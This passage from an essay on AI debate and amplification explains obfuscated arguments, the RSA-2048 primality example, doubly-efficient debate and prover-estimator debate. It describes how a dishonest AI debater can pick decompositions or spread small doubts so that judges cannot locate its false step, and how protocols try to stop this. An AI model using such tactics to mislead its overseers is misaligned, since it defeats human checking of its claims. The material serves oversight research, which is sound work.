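Barnes and colleagues had described a similar trick with numbers. Suppose the debaters can count exactly only in small blocks and must estimate anything larger, but know the total for a range of 1,024 blocks. Alice claims eight more than the total. She estimates each half of the range and adds four to each estimate, so the two figures add up to her claim. Bob has the same estimates, so he can't tell which half is more wrong and picks one at random. Alice then has an excess of only four to hide at the next halving. After ten halvings, there are roughly eight wrong counts among the 1,024 blocks, and Bob reaches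 one of them less than 1% of the time.

Showing the judge one path through the argument tree is therefore enough only if a debater knows which branches lead to the flaw. The 2018 argument counted the debaters' freedom to choose the decomposition as an advantage, but here a dishonest debater uses that freedom to choose a decomposition in which the opponent can't find the flaw. This can happen even if weak factored cognition holds and the judge could reject the false leaf in Alice's tree if someone pointed to it.

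### What the judge sees

A judge who distrusted every long argument with many steps that must all be right would often distrust honest arguments too. When Barnes and Christiano wrote out part of an honest argument for one physics question, it had about 30 nodes with less than half the tree expanded. Their argument for a question about three icebergs had more than 20 nodes and had reached a leaf in only one branch. At one node, they thought the honest side would probably lose and have to go back and restructure the argument around all the forces on the iceberg, including its buoyancy in air.

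Now Bob defends the truth with such a tree, and Alice objects as Bob did earlier, saying that there is a mistake somewhere but she can't tell where. She doesn't have to dispute any step strongly, because small doubts about each step can add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. In the larger honest tree, the biggest disagreement at a leaf was between about 100% and 96%. If 30 independent steps each had a 96% chance of being right, the chance of all of them being right would be only 29%.

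The judge then has to settle a disagreement between, say, 99.9% and 96% over a single step. If the step is sound and the judge accepts it, Bob gains 0.04 points. If the judge wrongly rejects it, he loses 3.7. On average, he gains only if the judge accepts sound steps at least 98.9% of the time. Barnes and Christiano thought judges would often need to be at least 99% confident, and that this was probably unreasonable. In Ought's experiment with film reviews, the results were consistent with people accepting a sound step about 81% of the time.

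Whether a complicated argument is honest or dishonest, the judge sees one debater say the chance of a flaw is low enough to trust it and the other say it isn't. Every step the judge checks in the honest argument is right, and so is almost every step in the dishonest one. In an argument with 1,024 leaves, the judge would have to check about 512 on average to find a single flaw, and all 1,024 to be sure there was none. A judge who trusts any argument in which nobody finds a flaw will accept the dishonest argument too, and one who distrusts long arguments of this form will reject the honest one too.

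Barnes and Christiano considered whether obfuscated arguments might be detectable because they don't follow the reasoning that led the debater to the belief. But honest arguments often don't follow that reasoning either, because an expert may reach a conclusion with a shortcut or an instinct and then have to write a much longer argument for a layperson who lacks it.

Bob, the honest debater, can avoid this problem if he convinces the judge that Alice would have found any flaw in his argument, because her failure to find one then counts in his favour. He might be able to do this when his proof follows familiar concepts, since an expert can usually tell which part of such a proof is suspect. The problem remains when Alice would not have found a flaw, when Bob doesn't know whether she would have, or when he knows that she would have, but only from seeing many similar cases, and can't show the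 judge.

### How far the evidence goes

Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that the best play in a debate may take more computing power than the debaters have. Barnes and Christiano claimed to add only that a dishonest person can often create such a situation in an ordinary debate, and that this seems hard to distinguish from honest play. They supported this with example trees and didn't report how often the tactic beat an honest opponent.

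Barnes told Filan that she and her colleagues hadn't "robustly experimentally shown" that dishonest debaters can do this. They had come up with a number of obfuscated arguments and judged that somebody could get good at making them with practice. She was pessimistic herself, but didn't think their evidence should necessarily convince other people.

A commenter on their post asked whether they had shown the arguments to other experts to see if they could find the flaw. Barnes replied that they hadn't done so systematically and would be excited if somebody did. She added that people may not be naturally good at this strategy even if AI models turn out to be. The commenter also wondered whether physics was a special case, which is untested too. The examples come from one book of puzzles, where debaters have strong intuitions about the answer but much weaker ones about each step of a long argument,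 and this makes obfuscation easier.

Barnes thought that experience with a subject helps a little. In mechanics she might notice that something looked suspicious, since arguments about energy tend to be simpler than arguments about forces. In quantum physics she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like. The judge lacks that experience in every debate that matters, and an obfuscated argument only has to look normal to the judge.

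### Debaters with and without limits

The result changed what Barnes and Christiano expected from debate in theory. The following table lists the problems that debate can settle correctly in the idealised 2018 setting, with a polynomial-time judge.

| Debaters | Rules | Class of problems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unlimited computing power | Ordinary debate | PSPACE |
| Unlimited computing power | With cross-examination | NEXP |
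| Polynomial time | With or without cross-examination | MA |

Irving and colleagues had proved the result for PSPACE. Ordinary debate can't go beyond PSPACE, because a computer can try every possible debate in turn while storing only one transcript at a time.

NEXP contains problems whose solutions can be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. For example, Alice may claim that she can colour an enormous map with three colours so that no two neighbouring countries match. The map is too large to fit in a transcript. With cross-examination, Bob asks one copy of Alice for the colour of one country and another copy for the colour of its neighbour. Neither copy knows what he asked the other. If no valid colouring exists, any colouring Alice has in mind gives two neighbours the same colour, and an all-powerful Bob knows which two to ask about. If the copies don't answer from a single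 colouring, he can catch them giving different colours for the same country.

MA (Merlin–Arthur) is the class of problems where Merlin can write a proof that Arthur checks in polynomial time, possibly using random coin tosses, with only a small chance of error. It is close to NP. If the debaters have only polynomial time, they can't search an exponentially large argument for its flaw, so the judge can trust only conclusions whose whole justification is short enough for a debater to go through.

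The researchers had not assumed that real debaters would have unlimited power, but they had hoped that a model's clever internal concepts would let it handle arguments that would be exponentially long in human language, and that debate would let it unpack the relevant part for the judge. They came to see this hope as "overly optimistic". Physicists can justifiably be 90% sure of far more answers than they can support with arguments that a layperson could check step by step in a reasonable time. Refuting a lie can therefore be harder than telling one when debaters have limited power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes the extreme case, in which a liar needs polynomial time to make an argument that takes exponential time to refute.

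Debate can still help with arguments too large for an unaided person to check. Barnes and Christiano thought the judge could trust an argument if picking steps at random would turn up a flaw, either because the argument is small compared with the computation spent on training or because its conclusion is wrong only if many steps are wrong. Suppose a false conclusion needs at least 100 false leaves out of 1,024. A random leaf is then false at least 10% of the time, and 20 independent debates would expose at least one false leaf at least 87% of the time. With a single false leaf, 20 debates would expose it about 2% of the time. Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions can't rest on arguments that small or robust.

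### Writing everything out, and debating the suspicion

Two remedies came up in the comments on their post. One was for each debater to write out a complete argument in advance, in language the judge understands. Each debater would read the other's argument and could quote any passage that was contradictory or unsupported, and the opponent would have to answer with the sentences that supported it.

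Barnes agreed that this works and said it was close to how she imagined people would run debate in practice. The approach works only for arguments short enough to write down in full. A model could write out and search 1,024 leaves quite easily, but 40 levels of splitting would give about 1.1 trillion. The approach therefore gives up the original hope that a short debate could check an argument far too long to write, and in the idealised setting it reaches only MA. It also makes much of the debate procedure unnecessary. Barnes and Christiano pointed out that with enough computing power to check every step, developers could have both debaters write out their arguments and train a model that imitates a human judge to check them.

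The other suggestion was for Bob to start a debate about whether Alice's argument is obfuscated. Barnes called this the obvious next step, but she expected Bob to have trouble justifying his suspicion. He might suspect the argument because he has solved many physics problems and this approach feels like it will get messy. To defend this in a debate, he would have to claim that the approach worked badly on both the first and second halves of the problems he has seen, and let Alice pick a half to dispute. Barnes told Filan that a model wouldn't retain how well each rule of thumb did on each example, so it couldn't play this debate well either.

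Barnes and Christiano hoped to deal with knowledge of this kind separately, through a proposal called imitative generalisation. It would search for written rules that people find plausible in advance and that help people predict the training data correctly. To label dog breeds, for instance, people would prefer a rule that describes huskies as grey, fluffy and wolf-like to one that calls any dog in the snow a husky, even if both fit the training pictures. People would check the rules once, so nobody would have to justify them from the data in every debate. Barnes didn't think they had a version that would work.

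Neither remedy changes who wins when nobody can find the flaw. Some later protocols do, including the one in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, but their guarantees depend on other conditions. In October 2026, Li and colleagues still called obfuscated arguments a major obstacle for the earlier protocols. Barnes and Christiano expected amplification to have its own version of the problem when a decomposition includes questions that the model can't answer. Their simplest illustration, about the prime factors of the very large number RSA-2048, applies to both debate and amplification.

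## One bad decomposition of RSA-2048 run through both schemes

Barnes and Christiano illustrate obfuscated arguments with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes, which nobody has published. A computer can show in less than a second that RSA-2048 isn't prime, but no known method lets ordinary computers find its factors in a reasonable time. So someone can argue that it is prime, and everyone can know the argument is wrong without anyone being able to point to the mistake.

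### Two ways to test a number

The obvious way to test whether a number is prime is to look for a factor other than 1 and itself. A number that isn't prime always has a prime factor no larger than its square root, so for 91 it is enough to try 2 to 9. This search is easy to split into two parts. Checking 2 to 5 finds no factor, but checking 6 to 9 finds 7, so 91 isn't prime.

The other way uses Fermat's little theorem. If N is an odd prime, dividing 2ᴺ⁻¹ by N leaves a remainder of 1. For example, 2⁶ is 64, which is 9 × 7 + 1. Dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 leaves a remainder of 64, so 91 can't be prime, but the calculation doesn't reveal its factors, 7 and 13.

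The theorem can be proved by dividing each even number from 2 to 2(N − 1) by N. If N is an odd prime, the remainders are 1 to N − 1 in some order. For N = 7, they are 2, 4, 6, 1, 3 and 5. The product of the even numbers therefore leaves the same remainder as the product of 1 to N − 1. But the product of the even numbers is also 2ᴺ⁻¹ times the product of 1 to N − 1, so 2ᴺ⁻¹ must leave a remainder of 1.

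Splitting the range and searching each part for a factor works well for 91 and is hopeless for RSA-2048, although the logic is the same. Correct answers about whether each part contains a factor lead to the correct conclusion, so the split meets Li and colleagues' definition of a decomposition. It is a bad decomposition of RSA-2048 only because no available model can answer the subquestions.

### In a debate

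Alice claims that RSA-2048 is prime. She then makes two claims, that it has no prime factor below a cutoff C and that it has none above C. She picks C so that both debaters think the two claims are equally likely to be true.

Taken literally, this split gives Bob too much information, because RSA-2048 has one factor below its square root and one above it. If C is below the square root, he knows the larger factor is above C, and if C is above it, he knows the smaller factor is below C. Alice can avoid this by considering only candidates up to the square root, so that exactly one of her two claims is false and Bob can't tell which.

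If he could always tell which half contained the factor, he could factor RSA-2048. Alice would keep splitting the range he attacked, and after about 1,024 splits only the factor would be left. If he has to guess each time, he reaches the factor about once in 10³⁰⁸ debates. In all the others, the judge checks a candidate that doesn't divide RSA-2048, and Alice's claim survives.

Bob's own argument consists of Fermat's theorem and the remainder for RSA-2048. Barnes and Christiano don't name the test their honest debater uses, but Fermat's fits their outline of a lemma and a claim that the lemma makes the test reliable. Alice can reply as Bob did, that one of his steps must be wrong although she can't say which. The judge then sees two arguments with the same kind of objection to each.

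### Why this example probably wouldn't defeat debate

Barnes and Christiano didn't think the example would cause a real problem for debate, because the two arguments differ in a way Bob might explain to the judge. Finding a mistake in the proof of a primality test is much easier than finding the factors of RSA-2048. If Bob's proof contained a mistake, Alice would probably have found it, so her failure to point one out is evidence that there isn't one, but Bob's failure to find a factor is almost no evidence that none exists.

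Disputes over his calculation are also easy to settle. Computing the remainder takes about 2,000 squarings, each followed by a division by N. If Alice says the result is wrong, the debaters can find the disputed step by repeatedly halving the sequence of steps, as they could in a long simulation without randomness. This works because both can compute every value.

A reader of the 2020 post asked why the judge couldn't verify every step of the honest argument. For a proof this short, a judge who knows some mathematics could. Barnes and Christiano chose the example because it is simple, and they thought developers should be able to recognise and ban dishonest arguments like it. They were more worried about cases where the honest argument is long too, and pointed out that mathematicians have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years.

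Barnes gave Filan an even cruder version of Alice's case, in which Alice says that RSA-2048 has no factors because her opponent can't name any. Filan objected that computers can efficiently test whether a number is prime. Barnes agreed that this resolves the RSA-2048 example, but not obfuscated arguments in general.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) suggests another way for Bob to expose Alice. He multiplies two large primes he has chosen, so he knows the factors, and asks a fresh copy of Alice, which hasn't seen the debate, whether the product has a factor in a given range. If the copy says no when the range contains one of his primes, he can show the judge that Alice claims to answer questions she can't.

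The test works only if Bob can create questions with hidden answers and the copy can't distinguish them from real ones. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives a counterexample to the idea that Bob can always create them. A cryptographic hash function scrambles an input into a shorter output, and nobody knows an efficient way to work backwards. If the question may ask for an input that produces any output, Bob can choose an input first and calculate its output. But if it must ask for an input that produces all zeros, he has no easier way to find one than Alice does.

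A commenter asked what would happen if the copy said it didn't know. One reply was that this answer would count against Alice only if Bob's question was about as hard as the ones in the debate, but the person replying didn't know how to state that condition usefully.

Participants in the same discussion considered how common such cases are. On a question such as which holiday is best, Alice may give the best answer she has found while knowing that a longer search could find a better one. Bob can often win if he gets more time, so developers could check whether the result changes when they give one side more computation. For RSA-2048, even a thousand times more computation is unlikely to help Bob, because partial progress towards a factor doesn't give him a partly better answer. Another participant thought obfuscation might be possible only in identifiable circumstances, because the liar has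 to spread the chance of error over many leaves.

### In amplification

Suppose H is intelligent but has never learned a primality test, and nobody is trying to mislead H. H asks whether RSA-2048 is prime and naturally looks for factors.

1. H asks X whether there is a factor from 2 up to C. X answers "no".
2. H asks whether there is one from C up to the square root. X answers "no".
3. H correctly reasons that a number with no factor up to its square root is prime, and answers "prime".
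4. X learns to answer "prime" when asked about RSA-2048.

With only two ranges, X can do no better than guess, so it might have answered "yes" to one of them. With more ranges, X is more likely to answer "no" to all of them. If H divides the candidates into ten ranges that are equally likely to contain the factor, "no" is 90% likely to be right for each. A model that always gives the most likely answer will answer "no" ten times. Nine of those answers are right, but H still wrongly concludes that none of the ranges contains the factor.

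Earlier training could easily have taught X to answer this way. Suppose the pool contained many questions about narrower ranges for the same number. Almost all of those ranges contain no factor, so "no" was almost always the correct answer. H built its answers about wider ranges from X's answers about narrower ones, so H also answered "no". A thousand or so of the more than 10³⁰⁸ ranges in the tree contain the factor, and the pool is very unlikely to include a question about one narrow enough for H to find the factor by division.

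Letting X state probabilities helps, but H still has to combine them properly. If H treats the ten answers as independent, H gets a 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% chance that RSA-2048 is prime, when the true chance is zero. The answers aren't independent, because ruling out nine ranges makes it certain that the factor is in the tenth. H could ask about the tenth range on the assumption that the other nine contain no factor. An X that knows RSA-2048 isn't prime would then say "yes", but it would be using the answer to H's original question, so the decomposition wouldn't help.

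X could also say that it doesn't know. H would then have no answer, which is much better than a confident wrong one, and might try another decomposition. This requires X to recognise which questions it can't answer. Developers could use Bob's test with planted factors to help with this, asking X about products of primes they had chosen themselves and seeing whether it says "no" for ranges that contain a factor. X has less reason than Alice to look for signs that a question is a test, because it isn't trying to win anything. Somebody would still have to suspect that questions about factors were the problem.

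### Without unpacking the whole tree

A reader of the 2020 post asked how obfuscated arguments matter for amplification. The reply, evidently from Barnes or Christiano, was that the equivalent in amplification is a decomposition containing questions the model doesn't know how to answer. This decomposition gives the wrong answer, and people can't always tell it apart "without unpacking the entire tree" from a good decomposition that gives the right answer.

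Suppose H knows Fermat's theorem and asks X whether the theorem is true and whether the remainder for RSA-2048 is 1. X says that the theorem is true and the remainder isn't 1, so H concludes that the number isn't prime. H sees two sensible questions, two definite answers and a valid inference, just as when H looks for factors.

Checking a few answers further down doesn't settle which tree to trust. If H asks how X knows there is no factor below C, the range splits into two narrower ones, and X says "no" to both. If H follows this down to one random candidate, dividing RSA-2048 by it confirms X's answer. H would have to unpack about 10³⁰⁸ candidates in the factor tree to be sure of finding the one that divides RSA-2048. The tree for Fermat's test is small enough to unpack completely, but if a question's good tree were also enormous, H couldn't check either tree in full.

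The person who replied planned to publish a post about this soon. Another reader who couldn't find it later asked for it and got no answer in the thread. The closest later statement appears to be a November 2021 reply, evidently by Christiano, in *Is Iterated Amplification still a current alignment paradigm that's being pursued?* It says that limits on the size of amplification's implicit tree basically mirror the limits on debate's. The tree can still be arbitrarily large relative to what the overseer can check, but the models' capability seems to limit its size. Christiano had discussed some of these issues before 2018 without knowing whether they would require a fundamental change to amplification or only small adjustments. These issues later motivated imitative generalisation.

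The 2021 reply adds a requirement that strong factored cognition leaves out. H has to find a decomposition whose answers combine correctly, and X also has to be able to learn those answers. HCH with enough people in it could check every candidate and correctly conclude that RSA-2048 isn't prime, but a trained X can't. The reply itself doesn't work through an example or estimate how often a human would choose a decomposition that X can't handle.

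### Accidents and incentives

In debate, a dishonest debater gains by finding a decomposition like Alice's. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* describes a dishonest debater splitting an easy problem into intractable ones, as Alice does when she replaces a quick calculation with a search for factors. If this wins debates, training will encourage it. Bob therefore has to handle the hardest arguments Alice can learn to make, including ones no person would have asked about.

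Amplification by imitation doesn't reward obfuscation. X only has to answer the questions H asks, many of which may be easy for it. Barnes made a similar comparison when Filan asked about arguments that persuade people without being valid. She thought that if the problem exists, debate will have it and amplification might, since amplification is more likely to "get lucky".

H can still easily make the mistake by accident. Most people would test a number by looking for factors, which works for the small numbers they have tried, and they wouldn't think of Fermat's test. So an H without number theory asks exactly the questions that Alice chose to mislead the judge, while the honest debater in a debate can bring in the test. Amplification by imitation avoids a deliberate liar here, but it also loses the decomposition that would have given the right answer, and it has no Bob to dispute X's two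 "no" answers.

Barnes told Filan that debate and amplification have "basically the same set of limitations". If a dishonest strategy wins in debate, she expected a corresponding problem in amplification, and if no dishonest strategy can win or even draw, she thought amplification should work. The RSA example doesn't fit her second claim unless H knows a good decomposition, because debate can probably handle the question but amplification can fail when H only knows how to look for factors. Barnes herself worried that she sometimes treated the two schemes as too interchangeable and might be missing important details.

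Developers could give amplification better decompositions by training the questioner to find them, as Irving and colleagues suggested in 2018. But if the questioner earns a reward whenever H finds the resulting answer convincing, it may learn to ask questions that X answers confidently and wrongly. Picking the best of many suggested decompositions has a similar effect. Suppose 1% of a model's suggestions have this flaw, and H always finds those the most convincing. If H chooses among 100 independent suggestions, the chance of picking a flawed one is 63%.

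A questioner rewarded for exposing inconsistencies would have a reason to ask X the questions from both decompositions. X would say that RSA-2048 has no factor in any range and also that it fails Fermat's test. These answers can't all be true, so H would know not to accept "prime" without looking further. H could then unpack the short tree for Fermat's test and find no mistake. If both trees were too large to unpack, H would know only that one of them contained a mistake.

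## Checking a long computation: protocols for debaters with limited computing power

In the RSA-2048 example, Bob knew that Alice was wrong but couldn't show where. The 2018 theory didn't cover this case because it assumed that debaters could compute anything. Later protocols replace that assumption with other conditions. Doubly-efficient debate (2023) requires a complete argument that is short enough for a debater to work through. Prover-estimator debate (2025) lets the debaters skip most of the argument, but an honest debater is sure to do well only if small errors in the parts of the argument wouldn't overturn the conclusion.

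### Halving a computation

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras consider a question that a fixed program can answer in T steps. The program can be a list of instructions in ordinary language, and some steps can be human judgements, such as whether a study has a clear methodological flaw. Alice claims the program returns "yes", and Bob disputes this.

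Alice states what the program's memory contains halfway through the computation, and Bob picks the half he claims contains a mistake. The debaters repeat this on the chosen half until a single step is left. The judge checks that step, which takes at most one human judgement.

In the small seating puzzle, for example, each bell moves people from seat 1 to 3, then to 8, 2, 5, 7, 4, 6 and back to 1, so someone who starts in seat 1 returns there after eight bells. Alice claims they end in seat 6. She says they are in seat 5 after four bells, which is true, so Bob picks the last four. She says they are in seat 7 after six bells, which is false, so Bob picks the fifth and sixth. She says they are in seat 7 after five bells, which is true. She is now claiming that the sixth bell moves someone from seat 7 to seat 7, but the rule sends seat 7 to seat 4, so she loses.

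In the prime-counting debate, Bob had to know how many primes each half contained. Here he can find the false half by running the program over the disputed stretch. That takes about T steps for his first choice, half as many for the second, and fewer than 2T in total. Allowing for some bookkeeping, the honest side's work grows as T log T, so refuting a lie about this kind of computation takes little more work than doing the computation honestly. The number of human judgements stays constant however long the program runs. The guarantee holds even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power.

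Human answers vary, so another version of the protocol handles uncertain judgements. Suppose Alice wants to leave a study out of a review of whether caffeine helps students learn. She states the probability that a person would call the study flawed, say 75%, and a random draw with that probability decides whether the debate treats it as flawed. If Bob objects, the judge asks many people and compares the share who call it flawed with Alice's figure.

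Small errors in these probabilities can add up, so the protocol needs a limit, K, on how sensitive the program is. If the probability of each human answer changes by at most some small amount, the probability of the program's result may change by at most K times that amount. A program that returns the answer to a single question has a K of 1. A program that returns "yes" only after 1,000 separate "yes" answers has a K of about 1,000. If each of those answers becomes 99.9% likely instead of certain, the chance of a final "yes" drops from 100% to 37%.

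The number of human judgements in the debate grows with K². If K is 1,000, the debate needs at least a million judgements while the program uses only 1,000, so the debate saves no human judgements. Even if K is 1, the judge would have to collect about 20 million answers to the disputed question under the constants in the written proof. The proof is about how the number of judgements grows, and it doesn't suggest practical numbers.

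Alice has little room to choose a misleading decomposition because the program fixes the steps. For open-ended questions, she may first propose her own plan and justify each step, and the debate then checks the plan and its execution. The bound on the honest debater's work doesn't include the work of finding such a plan, which was the hard part for the student looking for Euclid's proof.

Alice also has to write out her whole justification in steps that a person could check. This rules out the factor search as an argument that RSA-2048 is prime, since nobody can write out about 10³⁰⁸ divisions. It also rules out many honest arguments. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* applies the requirement to code review, where a model would have to document how and why every piece of its code works and answer every plausible criticism in advance.

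### When people need far more steps than the model

Everything an AI system does is a computation, and so is human judgement. If one ordinary kind of computer can simulate any other without an enormous slowdown, as most computer scientists believe, then every argument a model can follow can be rewritten as steps that people can follow. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* accepts this reasoning but points out that the human version may still be far too long. A model might have learned a quick rule of thumb whose full justification is about as long as the model's training data.

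Suppose a model solves a problem in 1,000 steps, and a person would need a million steps to check each one. The human version has a billion steps, and doubly-efficient debate would make the debaters go through all of them. A recursive debate looks much cheaper:

1. Alice writes out her 1,000 steps.
2. Bob challenges one of them.
3. Alice expands that step into its million human-sized steps.
4. Bob points to one of those, and the judge checks it.

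Alice now writes about a million steps instead of a billion. Adding more levels reduces the number further. With five levels of 100 steps each, she writes 500 steps instead of 10 billion.

To test this, the researchers gave the debaters a source of answers that contains everything the human judge knows and more, but sometimes returns "I don't know". Alice can fill her 1,000 steps with questions this source can't answer and give each a definite answer, only one of which is wrong. Neither debater knows which one, so Bob has to expand all 1,000 steps to be sure of catching her, which brings the total back to a billion.

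Planted questions, to which Bob secretly knows the answers, can help only if he can produce them. The researchers considered limiting debates to kinds of question where he always can. Bob would pick a question and a possible solution at random, and if the solution failed, he would ask the opposite question, for which that solution would work.

But the opposite question can be much harder. A computer can quickly find out whether a network contains a route of at most 50 steps between two points, but nobody knows an efficient general method for finding out whether it contains a route of more than 50 steps that never visits a point twice. Alice would lose for failing to answer questions that no model can answer.

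### The prover and the estimator

Prover-estimator debate is still recursive but gives the debaters different roles. Alice, the prover, breaks claims into parts and chooses which part to pursue. Bob, the estimator, only states probabilities, so he no longer has to find the mistake.

The debate opens with Alice answering "yes" or "no" and Bob stating the probability that the correct answer is "yes". A random draw with Bob's probability gives a provisional answer, and Alice earns a small reward if it matches hers. Each round then goes as follows:

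1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
2. She splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob goes through the subclaims in order and gives each a probability. A random draw settles each one provisionally, and his later probabilities can depend on the earlier draws.
4. A fixed rule works out from the draws whether the current claim would be true. If the result differs from Bob's probability in the direction Alice named, she gains from him in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, she pays him.
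5. Alice picks one subclaim, and the next round is about that one.

In the last round, human judgement replaces the draws. Alice's evidence for the final claim has to come from a copy of the model that hasn't seen the debate, so she can't tailor it to what she has already said.

The stakes rise from round to round, so a late gain can outweigh earlier losses. In the 2018 game, Bob chose where to look, and Alice passed if he chose badly. In this protocol, Alice has to say where Bob is wrong and in which direction, so she is at a disadvantage if she doesn't know.

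### Why hiding a mistake stops paying

Suppose Alice claims that RSA-2048 is prime, and the claim is split into ten ranges that are equally likely to contain the factor. Bob knows from Fermat's test that the number isn't prime, so he gives her claim a probability of 0%, and Alice wins nothing in the opening draw.

Bob then says there is a 90% chance that the first range contains no factor. If the draw gives no factor, he says 8/9 for the second range, then 7/8 for the third, and so on. If the first nine draws give no factor, he says 0% for the tenth. Once a draw has placed the factor in some range, he says 100% for each remaining range. The draws therefore always place a factor in exactly one range, so the rule always returns "not prime", which matches the 0% he began with. Bob's later estimates take the earlier draws into account, so he avoids H's mistake of treating the ten answers as independent.

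Averaged over the draws, Bob gives each range a 90% chance of being empty. Suppose Alice picks one and says that 90% is too low and that a judge could settle whether the range is empty. She gains 0.1 the nine times in ten that it is empty and loses 0.9 the one time in ten that it contains the factor. Her average gain is zero, as it would be if she said 90% was too high. To gain on average, she would have to know something about the factor's location that Bob's estimates miss, and she could then help find the mistake.

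In most arguments, the flaws are spread less evenly than in this one. For the general case, the researchers prove that there is always a Bob whose estimates Alice can't, on average, tell apart from the truth. To construct him, they start with arbitrary estimates, look for a bet on which Alice could profit, adjust the estimates to remove that profit, and repeat. This takes a limited number of adjustments, so the resulting Bob isn't much larger than Alice.

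Nobody can carry out this procedure, because each adjustment requires the true answers. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but training would have to find him some other way. His size also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in each split, so the method needs splits with few subclaims. Nine subclaims have 512 possible combinations of true and false, and the bound on Bob's size contains at least the square of that number, about 262,000.

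### Nine steps of a proof and nine drug trials

Now suppose Alice is honest and defends a true theorem with a proof of nine steps, all correct and necessary. Bob dishonestly gives the theorem a probability of 0%. He can keep his estimates consistent by claiming that exactly one step is wrong and that each step is equally likely to be the wrong one. He then gives each step a probability of 8/9, so his error on any step is only 1/9, about 11%.

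If each step has nine parts of its own, he can divide the error among them again, and his largest error shrinks to 1/81. After six levels it is 1/531,441. The judge confirms the last claim, and Alice receives almost no reward for showing that the original claim is completely false.

These are the same kind of estimates that an honest Bob gives when Alice hides a mistake. In both cases, he claims there is a flaw somewhere and spreads the doubt evenly. Barnes and Christiano's judge couldn't tell an honest long argument from an obfuscated one, and Bob's estimates don't help. The protocol decides such cases in favour of the debater who doubts the argument.

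By contrast, overlapping evidence can force Bob into a large error on a single piece of it. Suppose Alice claims that a drug lowers blood pressure, and the rule accepts the claim if at least five of nine trials found that it works. In fact, all nine did. To make the claim look false in every draw, Bob must make at least five trials fail each time. His errors therefore average at least 5/9 per trial, so he is wrong by at least that much on some trial, which Alice can pick.

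Stability measures this difference. A decomposition is stable to degree ρ if, whenever the probability of every subclaim is off by at most ε, the probability of the main claim is off by at most ρε. When ρ is small, Bob can't create a large error in the main claim by making small errors in the subclaims.

| | Nine steps, all needed | Nine trials, five needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Largest error Bob can get away with on a subclaim | 1/9 | 5/9 |
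| ρ | 9 | 1.8 |
| The same error after six levels | 1 in 531,441 | 1 in 34 |
| Alice's assured reward after six levels, if the highest stake is 1 | 1 in 4.8 million | 1 in 61 |

The smallest error Bob can "get away with" is the smallest one that still lets his numbers add up to his false conclusion. The guaranteed reward is 1/ρ⁷, because the stakes rise by a factor of ρ at each of the six levels and once more after the opening draw.

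Because the stakes rise this way, Bob loses more by being dishonest than he gains. In a debate with one level and a ρ of 1.8, the stakes are 0.31 in the opening draw, 0.56 in the first round and 1 in the last. If Bob honestly gives the claim about the drug 100%, Alice earns 0.31. If he gives it 0%, she misses that reward but earns at least 0.56 later, because either his estimates for the trials contradict his 0%, or the judge finds that he was at least 56% off on the trial she picked.

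ρ also depends on the margin of the vote. If only five of the nine trials found an effect, Alice needs all of them, and ρ rises to 5. If six did, ρ is 3. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* compares this to sensitivity analysis in a meta-analysis, where researchers drop one study at a time to see whether the conclusion changes.

In code review, a stable argument would be a set of tests that together show the code works, even if Bob isn't sure that any one of them proves much.

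### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem has two parts. The first concerns an honest Alice and needs two conditions, which have to hold for nearly all the questions in the pool:

- **Provability.** Among the strategies available to Alice, there is one that correctly answers the original question, every subquestion in its decomposition and every leaf.
- **Stability.** The decomposition is stable to the degree ρ on which the designers based the stakes.

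If both conditions hold, an honest Alice can guarantee herself a reward of at least 1/ρ raised to the number of levels plus one, whatever Bob does and however much computing power he has.

The second part concerns a dishonest Alice and needs neither condition. For every Alice, there is a Bob of limited size who limits her average reward to roughly that minimum times the share of questions she answers correctly. An Alice who is right 70% of the time can't average much more than 70% of what she would earn by being honest, even if her arguments are unstable and contain many subclaims that nobody can check.

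The two parts fit together if Alice must choose a strategy first and Bob then plays his best reply. Any Alice who does as well as she can under this arrangement answers nearly all questions correctly. The researchers recommend imitating this order in training by updating Bob several times for each update to Alice.

Developers could also use Alice's average reward to check whether training had worked. If the questions have no stable decomposition that she can handle, her reward stays below a known threshold. Developers wouldn't get a useful answer in that case, but the low reward would be a warning not to trust the debate's result.

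In a July 2026 revision, the researchers corrected an error in the preprint's main theorem. Stability now concerns each subclaim's overall probability, as in the example with the trials, instead of its probability given the earlier draws.

The result holds on average, so the judge may still reward the wrong side in a particular debate. Bob's size also depends on how finely he has to control Alice's reward. The margin of error in the second part must be smaller than the reward for honesty, and the bound on Bob's size grows as the inverse square of that margin. This contributes a factor of about 3,700 for the trials in the table and about 23 trillion for the proof. An unstable argument therefore lowers the reward for honesty and also makes the Bob needed to deter dishonesty impractically large.

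### Comparing the first condition with amplification

Weak factored cognition requires only that a good tree exists. Provability also requires the model to know the answer at every point in the tree, which is very close to amplification's requirement that X can learn correct answers to all the subquestions H asks. On this point, debate between debaters with limited computing power assumes no less than amplification does.

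The schemes still differ in who picks the subquestions. An honest Alice needs one decomposition whose subquestions she can answer, such as Fermat's test for RSA-2048, while an amplified model must answer the subquestions a person chooses. But the theorem doesn't show that training will lead Alice to a good decomposition, and it takes the rule for combining subanswers as given.

Amplification and debate also differ in what happens when the model doesn't know the subanswers. In amplification by imitation, X's confident guesses go into H's answer, which X then learns to imitate. In prover-estimator debate, Alice can't expect to gain from such guesses, because Bob can state how uncertain they are. Bob must be as capable as the theorem requires for this protection to hold, and amplification has no such requirement.

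Stability helps amplification too, although only this kind of debate seems to require it. If X answers each subquestion correctly 90% of the time, independently, it gets all nine steps of a proof right only 39% of the time, while a majority vote over nine trials is right 99.9% of the time. Amplification has no opponent looking for the weakest point, so X's mistakes needn't fall where they do the most damage. But a model that has learned to make the same mistake everywhere loses that advantage.

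### Independent evidence and other limits

Stable arguments may be rare. The researchers offer one general way to make them, which is to replace every human judgement in an argument with a majority vote over many independent pieces of evidence. If each piece is right two times out of three, a vote among nine is right about 86% of the time.

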